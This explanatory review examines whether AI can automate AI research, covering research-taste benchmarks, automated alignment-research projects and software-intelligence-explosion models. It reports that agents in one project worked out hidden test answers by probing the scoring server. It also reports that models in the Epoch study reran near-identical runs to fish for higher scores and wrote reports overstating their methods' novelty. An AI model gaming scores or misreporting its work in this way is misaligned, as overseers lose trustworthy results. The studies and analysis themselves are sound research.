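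The 24 human experts worked under the same limits, with the same coding agent and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the baseline. They compared how much chip time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

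Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but by an uncertain amount. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because experts are expensive. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Their final scores, ignoring chip time, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have therefore improved mainly by reaching good results with fewer wasted experiments, and less by reaching better results.

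To check how original the work was, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a component that did not exist in the literature. None counted as an invention, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72 per cent of the experts' submissions combined published methods, 20 per cent tuned a known one and 8 per cent modified one. The benchmark allows only 40 hours on one chip, which gives nobody much chance to invent a component, so it cannot show whether AI is capable of doing so.

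The models were weaker at deciding which results to trust. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the scoring method, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts did not attempt this version, so they might have done worse too. The drop still fits Hassabis's point that an unclear goal makes the work harder. TasteVal doesn't test how models choose a problem.

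### Replacing taste with many attempts

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which AI agents chose their own approaches as well as their experiments. The agents worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. On the project's scale, 0 per cent means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 100 per cent means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

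Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 23 per cent. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 97 per cent for about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Several succeeded with approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

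The comparison somewhat favours the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked 112 hours in total, and they were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the server that scored them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this let the agents fit their answers to the test. Some agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating.

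The best method still scored 94 per cent in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding on problems the agents had not worked on. But when Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

People also supplied some of the judgement about what to try. They chose the problem, designed the score and gave each agent a different starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. These directions were vague but made a large difference. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and scored a little under 69 per cent, almost three times the researchers' score.

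Wen and colleagues suggest that AI may need variety more than taste, if all that matters is the final result. An agent that can't tell good ideas from bad ones can try both and keep what works. AlphaEvolve does this, so it can use a language model whose suggestions are often useless. The approach requires attempts that take little time and compute and can be scored reliably. In Wen and colleagues' project, each training run used a small model and took less than two hours. A company can't try hundreds of ideas if each one needs thousands of chips for weeks, and ideas that work on small models may fail on large ones, as the project's best ideas seem to have done.

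In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals from six safety researchers closed 20 per cent. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their proposals, so the comparison mostly shows that repeated attempts help. Claude's methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which the earlier project's failure had put in doubt. However, Claude's ideas varied little. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, 98 per cent of its proposals used the same published technique.

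### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgement with that of its researchers during ordinary work. It looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did.

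Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. Anthropic says the moments were chosen because the researchers had made mistakes, so the result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than its researchers. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

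These two results allow a rough calculation if we assume that every decision belongs to one of the two groups and that any suggestion not judged better counts as a loss. A model that wins 64 per cent of the time when the researchers took a wrong turn, and 20 per cent of the time when they did not, would break even only if about 68 per cent of their decisions were wrong turns. That seems high for skilled people, so the researchers probably had better judgement overall. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if researchers could tell when to listen to it. Because all the models faced the same decisions, the rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence that models are improving than either figure is that they outperform people.

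*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The estimated agreement among the researchers themselves was 77 per cent.

### Research without a score to climb

Two projects in 2026 gave AI agents more of the research process to do on their own, and both ended badly for the agents.

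*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in which AI agents had to invent a new post-training method for language models. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and the first two models tested had not been trained on the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time.

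OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain after Epoch adjusted for Sol's method being slower, and it seems to have done so by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and both wrote reports that made their methods sound newer and more useful than they were. In its notes, Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would have to check all such work carefully, which removes much of the benefit of giving it to an AI.

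The models' failure to match SDPO doesn't show that they are worse than a typical researcher. Epoch chose an idea that was already known to work, and many people given the same problem and chips would not have thought of it either. The test also covered only one invention.

As well as lacking ideas, some models struggled to make a good idea work when they already knew about it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, appeared to know about SDPO from their training. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of it, but Fable 5.1 gave up on it after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 could not match the original result even when it was given the paper's text.

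The same weakness appeared in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model meets data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate funds for chips. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

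The agents did all of the engineering without help, apart from one software bug that the team fixed. Nine of the project's 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors. The agents' first ideas were also good, and similar to those the human authors had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, rejected them quickly and settled for weaker ones. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. By Hassabis's standard these were poor experiments, because a negative result from a small, unsuitable dataset rules out very little.

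AI reviewers repeatedly warned the agents about many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing course. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

TasteVal also tested Opus 4.8, whose multiplier of 0.84 was close to the experts' level. So the model was nearly as good as an expert at choosing experiments when it had a clear score to improve, but its work was far below publishable standard when it had to decide what would count as an answer. The two projects used different software and grading methods, but these differences alone are unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

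Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the work. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same problems. Both models are now several months old, which is a long time at the pace TasteVal found.

### Solving a problem and choosing one

In July 2025, Hassabis thought that AI might soon solve hard conjectures, but he distinguished this from coming up with them. AI has since settled famous open problems in mathematics, including some that people had worked on for decades, and it did so sooner than most people expected. For example, an OpenAI model found a new method for multiplying very large matrices, advancing a line of research that goes back to Strassen in 1969.

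These results are evidence that AI can take more than small steps. A problem that experts have failed to solve for decades usually needs a new approach, and finding one takes a kind of judgement about what to try. But people chose the problems. By the time a conjecture is famous, generations of mathematicians have decided that it is important, stated it exactly and ruled out many of the easy approaches. A proof is also either right or wrong, however it was found. Someone trying to build a better language model has none of these advantages.

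Evidence from other fields suggests that AI is improving more slowly at choosing research questions than at answering them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this comparison measures how well AI predicts human choices, so an AI with excellent ideas that nobody else had would score badly. Measuring agreement with human experts, as TASTE does, has the same drawback. Nobody has yet found a good way to score a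 research question before someone has spent months answering it.

### Does AI progress depend on leaps?

Anthropic argues that AI may not need much taste to speed up its own development. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most of the work in between is making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that most past gains in efficiency came from many small changes, which supports Anthropic's argument.

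Anthropic expects progress to speed up even if Claude never develops good taste, because people could set directions and leave the rest to AI. It estimates that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, if that share were 5 per cent and AI made everything else 100 times as fast, the work as a whole would go about 17 times as fast. If the share were 30 per cent, the speedup would be only about threefold. Both figures leave out the time experiments spend running on chips, so the real gain would be smaller.

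Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same law. They expect rapid progress on narrow goals with a clear score, such as making models more efficient, but not broad self-improvement, because the parts that AI can't do will hold back the rest. They acknowledge that they are known as sceptics in this debate and that their position could influence their research.

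Counting improvements can understate the importance of large ones, because many small improvements can depend on a single large one. Thousands of researchers have spent years refining the transformer, and most of those refinements would not exist without it. If each basic design can be improved only so far, the long-run rate of progress depends on new designs, even though they make up a tiny share of the work. Nobody knows how much further the transformer can be improved.

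It is also unclear whether a leap requires an unusual question. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on machine translation, where researchers were already competing to raise a standard score. An AI system working on the same goal could in principle have found the same design. Researchers could not tell from the translation score that the design would also suit almost every other task in AI. They discovered that by trying it on those tasks, at increasing expense.

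The failures of 2026 suggest a more ordinary obstacle, which is poor judgement. The agents in the Kirgis study failed because they gave up on reasonable ideas after weak tests and carried on with poor ones after good criticism, not because they lacked an idea as big as the transformer. Fable 5.1 did much the same with SDPO. Incremental research needs good judgement too, since each wrong turn ties up chips that a better experiment could have used. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for work such as kernels and training speed, where a quick, trustworthy test can replace judgement, and weaker for decisions that people still make, such as which small-scale result justifies a large training run.

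Anthropic also thinks that AI may acquire taste after lacking it for a time, as happened with explaining jokes. The rapid rise in TasteVal multipliers makes that plausible for choosing experiments, but there are no comparable measurements over time for choosing problems.

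## When would the loop accelerate by itself?

Suppose AI could do all of AI research, including choosing what to try. Progress would probably jump at first, because a company could run far more AI researchers than the number of people it could hire. It is less clear whether progress would then keep getting faster. Each improvement would let the same chips support more or better AI researchers, but it would also use up one of the easier ideas. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI ability rises faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, happens only if research capacity grows quickly enough to make up for the remaining ideas being harder.

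### More researchers, harder ideas

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made its methods efficient enough for the same chips to run two such researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so the loop slows down.

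If the number of papers needed for each doubling instead rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. These times add up to no more than eight months, however many doublings there are. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings speed up only if the work needed for each one grows by less than a factor of two, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

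Economists use a more general version of this model. Let *S* be software efficiency, *R* the research input and *g* the growth rate of *S*. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units,

*g* = *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *S*<sup>−β</sup>

Lambda (λ) measures how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research input speeds up progress by about 52 per cent. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency slows progress by about 29 per cent unless research increases.

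While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies add researchers and equipment. Software efficiency, *S*, can then grow steadily, with the extra research just offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *S*, so *S* grows λ/β times as fast as *R*. This ratio is *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

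If AI does all the research on fixed chips, *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate becomes *S*<sup>λ−β</sup>, and each doubling of *S* takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the last. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the tenth takes about 16 days and the twentieth about 8. Infinitely many doublings would take about 15 months in total.

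With λ = 0.35 and β = 0.5, *r* is 0.7 and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last. The tenth takes two and a half months and the twentieth about seven. A loop that slows down can still start fast, and in this example software efficiency doubles about eight times in the first year and about four in the second. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that AI software efficiency now doubles about four times a year.

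### Physical limits and the first jump

The acceleration can't continue for ever, because there must be a limit to how much useful work a chip can do. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how far away that limit is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assume that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 30 years of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They also assume that training the first AI able to replace every AI researcher will take about 10<sup>28</sup>, or 10,000 times as many. Better software could close that gap and then go further, since people learn from limited material and biology constrains their brains. They estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after that point, though they say this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

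In their simulations, *r* falls steadily with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. The median starting value is 1.2, so *r* drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from then on. With every parameter set to its median, the feedback raises the pace by less than 15 per cent before the slowdown begins.

Most of the speed in this median case comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They guess this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it has recently been, with a median of 8.

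They then ran the model many times with different values. In about 60 per cent of runs, AI made more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in one year. In about 20 per cent, it made more than ten years' worth. A very fast year therefore depends at least as much on the size of the first jump as on whether *r* is above 1.

### Estimates of *r*

No company has yet handed all its research to AI, so researchers estimate *r* from past data. They compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast the research behind it grew.

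Eth and Davidson collected several such estimates by Epoch AI. For training image-recognition systems, *r* was about 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Image recognition is probably the best guide to language models, because the two use similar methods.

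Davidson and Houlden started from the 1.4 and adjusted it in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training and scaffolds add further gains | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer look for methods that suit ever larger stocks of chips | 1.7 |
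| Some of the easier ideas will be gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

The steps are all reasonable, but they are mostly judgements, and the result depends on all of them. Without the first adjustment, the final figure would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with about a 60 per cent chance that it is above 1. Eth and Davidson had earlier estimated *r* at 0.5 to 2 for fixed chips and put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent.

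Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for language models directly. Their central estimate was above 1 when they measured research by the number of published papers, and about 0.96 when they used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing since 2022. Neither measure is good. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a method from computer vision that the transformer uses. OpenAI's inputs leave out the academic research the company draws on.

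Ho and Whitfill's estimate of *r*, 0.96, assumes that software efficiency grows about threefold a year. In February 2026, Ho revised this growth rate to about tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Ho expects the revision to raise estimates of *r* several-fold. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, though, it only about doubles *r*, from 0.96 to 2, because *r* depends on how many times efficiency doubles each year, which rises from 1.6 to 3.3.

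Ho also gives a reason to think that such estimates are too high. Some improvements increase efficiency more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

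A company could therefore have seemed to make rapid progress in software just by using the same two ideas in ever larger training runs. On a fixed stock of chips, this source of progress would run out. The evidence is not strong, because the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> operations and results for larger runs are extrapolated. The evidence also covers little of the effect of better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress. Ho leans against an explosion but gives about a 15 per cent chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year.

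All these estimates treat software as a single quantity, which implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead separates efficiency, which is how much research an AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

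An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output, much as in Amdahl's law. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, an AI that can do half of the tasks could raise output at most about sixfold, however efficient it became, and one that can do 90 per cent could raise it at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

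Tadepalli estimated the returns to each kind of progress, both of which must be above 1 for the loop to accelerate by itself. The estimate for capability, based on how quickly AI has become able to complete longer tasks, is 3.45 (95 per cent range 0.6 to 8.22). The estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore narrow the range more than anything else in the model. The 49 per cent leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments, which would lower it.

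### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

AI researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers leaves each one with fewer chips for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments.

One common formula, named after the economists Cobb and Douglas, multiplies labour *L* and computing *C*, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the two are equally important,

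*R* = *L*<sup>0.5</sup> × *C*<sup>0.5</sup>

With fixed chips, 9 times the labour gives 3 times the research input, so adding labour always helps, but by less and less. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this formula in reverse to infer how much AI must be helping researchers.

In the first worked example, this means research input rises only with the square root of software efficiency, which halves *r* from 1.2 to 0.6. Each doubling then takes 1.15 times as long as the last, instead of 0.93 times, so the loop slows down.

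Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research input at AI companies, which divides *r* by three. That puts all their estimates below 1 and would reduce the figure of 2, based on Ho's faster rate of progress, to about 0.7. Davidson and Houlden also adjust *r* for fixed chips, but they reduce it by only a quarter. Dividing by three instead would have lowered their median from 1.2 to about 0.5. Much of the disagreement about *r* comes from the size of this adjustment.

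A second formula, CES ("constant elasticity of substitution"), can put a hard limit on research input while the chips stay fixed. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. The limit applies when the elasticity is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula is the same as Cobb-Douglas. The table assumes equal weight for labour and computing. The column for 900 times the labour matches Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation, which is 30 copies of each researcher working at 30 times the speed.

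| Elasticity | Research input with 9 times the labour | With 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.91 | 2.8 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 2.7 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the elasticity is below 1, the loop must eventually fade, because research input stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find. The only exception is if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

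Economists have estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in other industries. Epoch AI has cited an estimate of about 0.7 for US manufacturing, which would limit the gain to about sixfold. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the usual economic estimates imply limits between twofold and 100-fold.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself, using how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research chips from 2014 to 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. Their simpler model gave an elasticity of 2.58, because the companies shifted strongly towards chips. At that value, labour can easily replace computing, and an explosion is possible whenever *r* is above 1.

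The other model assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. These experiments needed more compute as the models grew. This model gives an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, no amount of extra thinking can replace an experiment.

The data can't show which model is right because they include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the estimate for large experiments badly wrong.

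Davidson, writing for Forethought, doubts that chips would stop an explosion early. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments. Studies of factories measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. They also usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion could involve changes of a thousandfold or more. Davidson also finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only sixfold.

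Davidson also argues that experiments near the size of the largest models may not be essential. The world's capacity to run them has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down. Ho's later analysis weakens this argument. If much of the measured progress came from using a few old ideas at larger scale, it could have continued even while a shortage of large experiments made new ideas harder to find.

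Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, 900 times the labour still gives 10 times the research input, so the shortage of chips would matter mainly later. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new chips.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, also leaves open whether a chip shortage would prevent acceleration. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. Companies would also keep buying chips, which would ease the shortage and make acceleration more likely than in any model that holds the number of chips fixed.

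### The time it takes to train a model

A company can't benefit from a better training method until it trains a new model, which can take months. Improvements to scaffolds avoid this delay, but in many experiments with self-rewriting agents, later rounds brought smaller gains.

Eth and Davidson point out that better methods can also shorten training. If a company makes training 30 times as efficient, it could finish training three times as fast and still put a tenfold gain into a better model. Suppose the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before. Any number of runs would then fit into 20 months. If each run took 75 per cent as long, they would fit into eight months.

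Davidson has estimated that retraining would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI one to three times as long. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, the chances of a very fast year changed by no more than two percentage points.

These calculations assume that training runs can keep getting shorter. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some computations have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they can't remove this waiting. For example, if no training run could take less than a month, a company could train at most 12 successive generations of models a year.

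Trammell sees the same problem in research as a whole. The standard model sets no limit on how fast progress can be, given enough researchers. But no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and learn from the results. AI researchers likewise have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they find.

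Davidson and Houlden partly allow for this by treating extra copies as less useful than extra speed. In their model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. But more copies always help in their model, whereas Trammell argues that only so many researchers can usefully work together at any given time.

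The outcome then depends on how fast that limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, an explosion happens later and more gradually. If it rises even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Few researchers have studied this limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

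### The older debate about speed

The main disagreements about takeoff speed are older than these models. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. According to Davidson and Houlden, he argued in 2013 that an intelligence explosion could last "months or years, or days or seconds", using evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. In the standard model, his view means that *r* is well above 1 and the limits are far away.

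Hanson also expected AI to make growth much faster, but across the whole economy rather than inside one project. Hanson argued that ability comes from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which people in different places develop and then trade or copy. If so, most of the research input a project needs comes from outside it, and improving its own software does little to increase that input. AI companies' reliance on academic research, which makes *r* hard to measure, is some evidence for Hanson's view. That evidence would weaken if AI could produce the research inside a company.

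In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of takeoff as the effort going into improving a system divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. The standard model has the same form, with *R*<sup>λ</sup> as the effort and *S*<sup>β</sup> as the resistance. Bostrom was unsure how fast a takeoff would be but considered days or weeks plausible. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers do not adequately support their growth assumptions. The later estimates of *r* are attempts to supply that support, but so far they fall on both sides of 1.

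Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that AI would be moderately good at improving AI before it became extremely good at it. AI would then start speeding up its own development while people still did much of the research, and the world would already be changing fast by the time AI took over the rest. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Such a takeoff would be slower than the one Yudkowsky forecast but much faster than current growth, which takes decades to double the world economy.

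A gradual start also means weaker AI systems use up some of the easy improvements first. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which AI's contribution builds up over five years, and their main conclusions stayed the same. They think AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be 3 times as fast as it has been and possibly 10 times, but not 30 times without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

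Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that fast progress in the laboratory would change the world quickly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that businesses and public institutions take decades to adopt a major technology, because they have to reorganise their work and make sure it is safe. Their argument is more about AI's effects than about *r*, so they could be right even if software progress accelerated. But slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow the loop, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has access to it.

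## Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Most models of a self-accelerating loop start from the point when AI does all the research. No company has reached that point, but AI already does part of the work, so some speed-up should be visible. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, probably mostly because of AI. That figure is uncertain, and much of the evidence behind it is secret. It is also far lower than the estimated increases in how much code Anthropic's engineers produce and how fast its staff feel they work.

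### Code output and staff estimates

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Google's parent company, Alphabet, says AI generates about half of Google's new code. These shares don't measure how fast the work goes. If Claude wrote all the code at the same speed as the engineers it replaced, its share would be 100 per cent but output would not change.

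Output per engineer is more informative. The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. One reason is that staff now use Claude for work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had long put them off and would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

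Counting lines of code also doesn't measure their quality. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model judged the results.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such surveys have a poor record. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, examined an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted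 one missing answer as a "no".

METR's own trials are one reason for this caution. In early 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

In a second trial, which began in August 2025, ten returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, though neither result clearly differs from zero (METR, 2026). METR believes these figures are too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would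 take 20 by hand. The trial also paid only a third as much as the first. So surveys may exaggerate the effect of AI while voluntary trials now understate it, and neither covers the research that AI companies do.

### What eight times the code implies

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out from the code figures how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. Let *M* be the increase in code output and β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI helps only with coding, the simplest model gives a researcher speed-up of

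*U* = *M*<sup>β</sup>

If researchers produce eight times as much code and spend half their time coding, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. AI would then be as useful as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything.

This is the Cobb-Douglas formula again, with code and other work in place of labour and chips. Kwa also tried the more general CES formula, in which code can be a better or worse substitute for other research work.

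| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 (good substitutes) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The speed-up in research barely changes with how useful extra code is. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so an eightfold increase in code means AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours. If extra code is very useful, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller gain in coding speed explains the same increase.

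The result depends more on how much time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa's figure of one half is roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. If the true share was a third, the first formula gives a speed-up of exactly 2.

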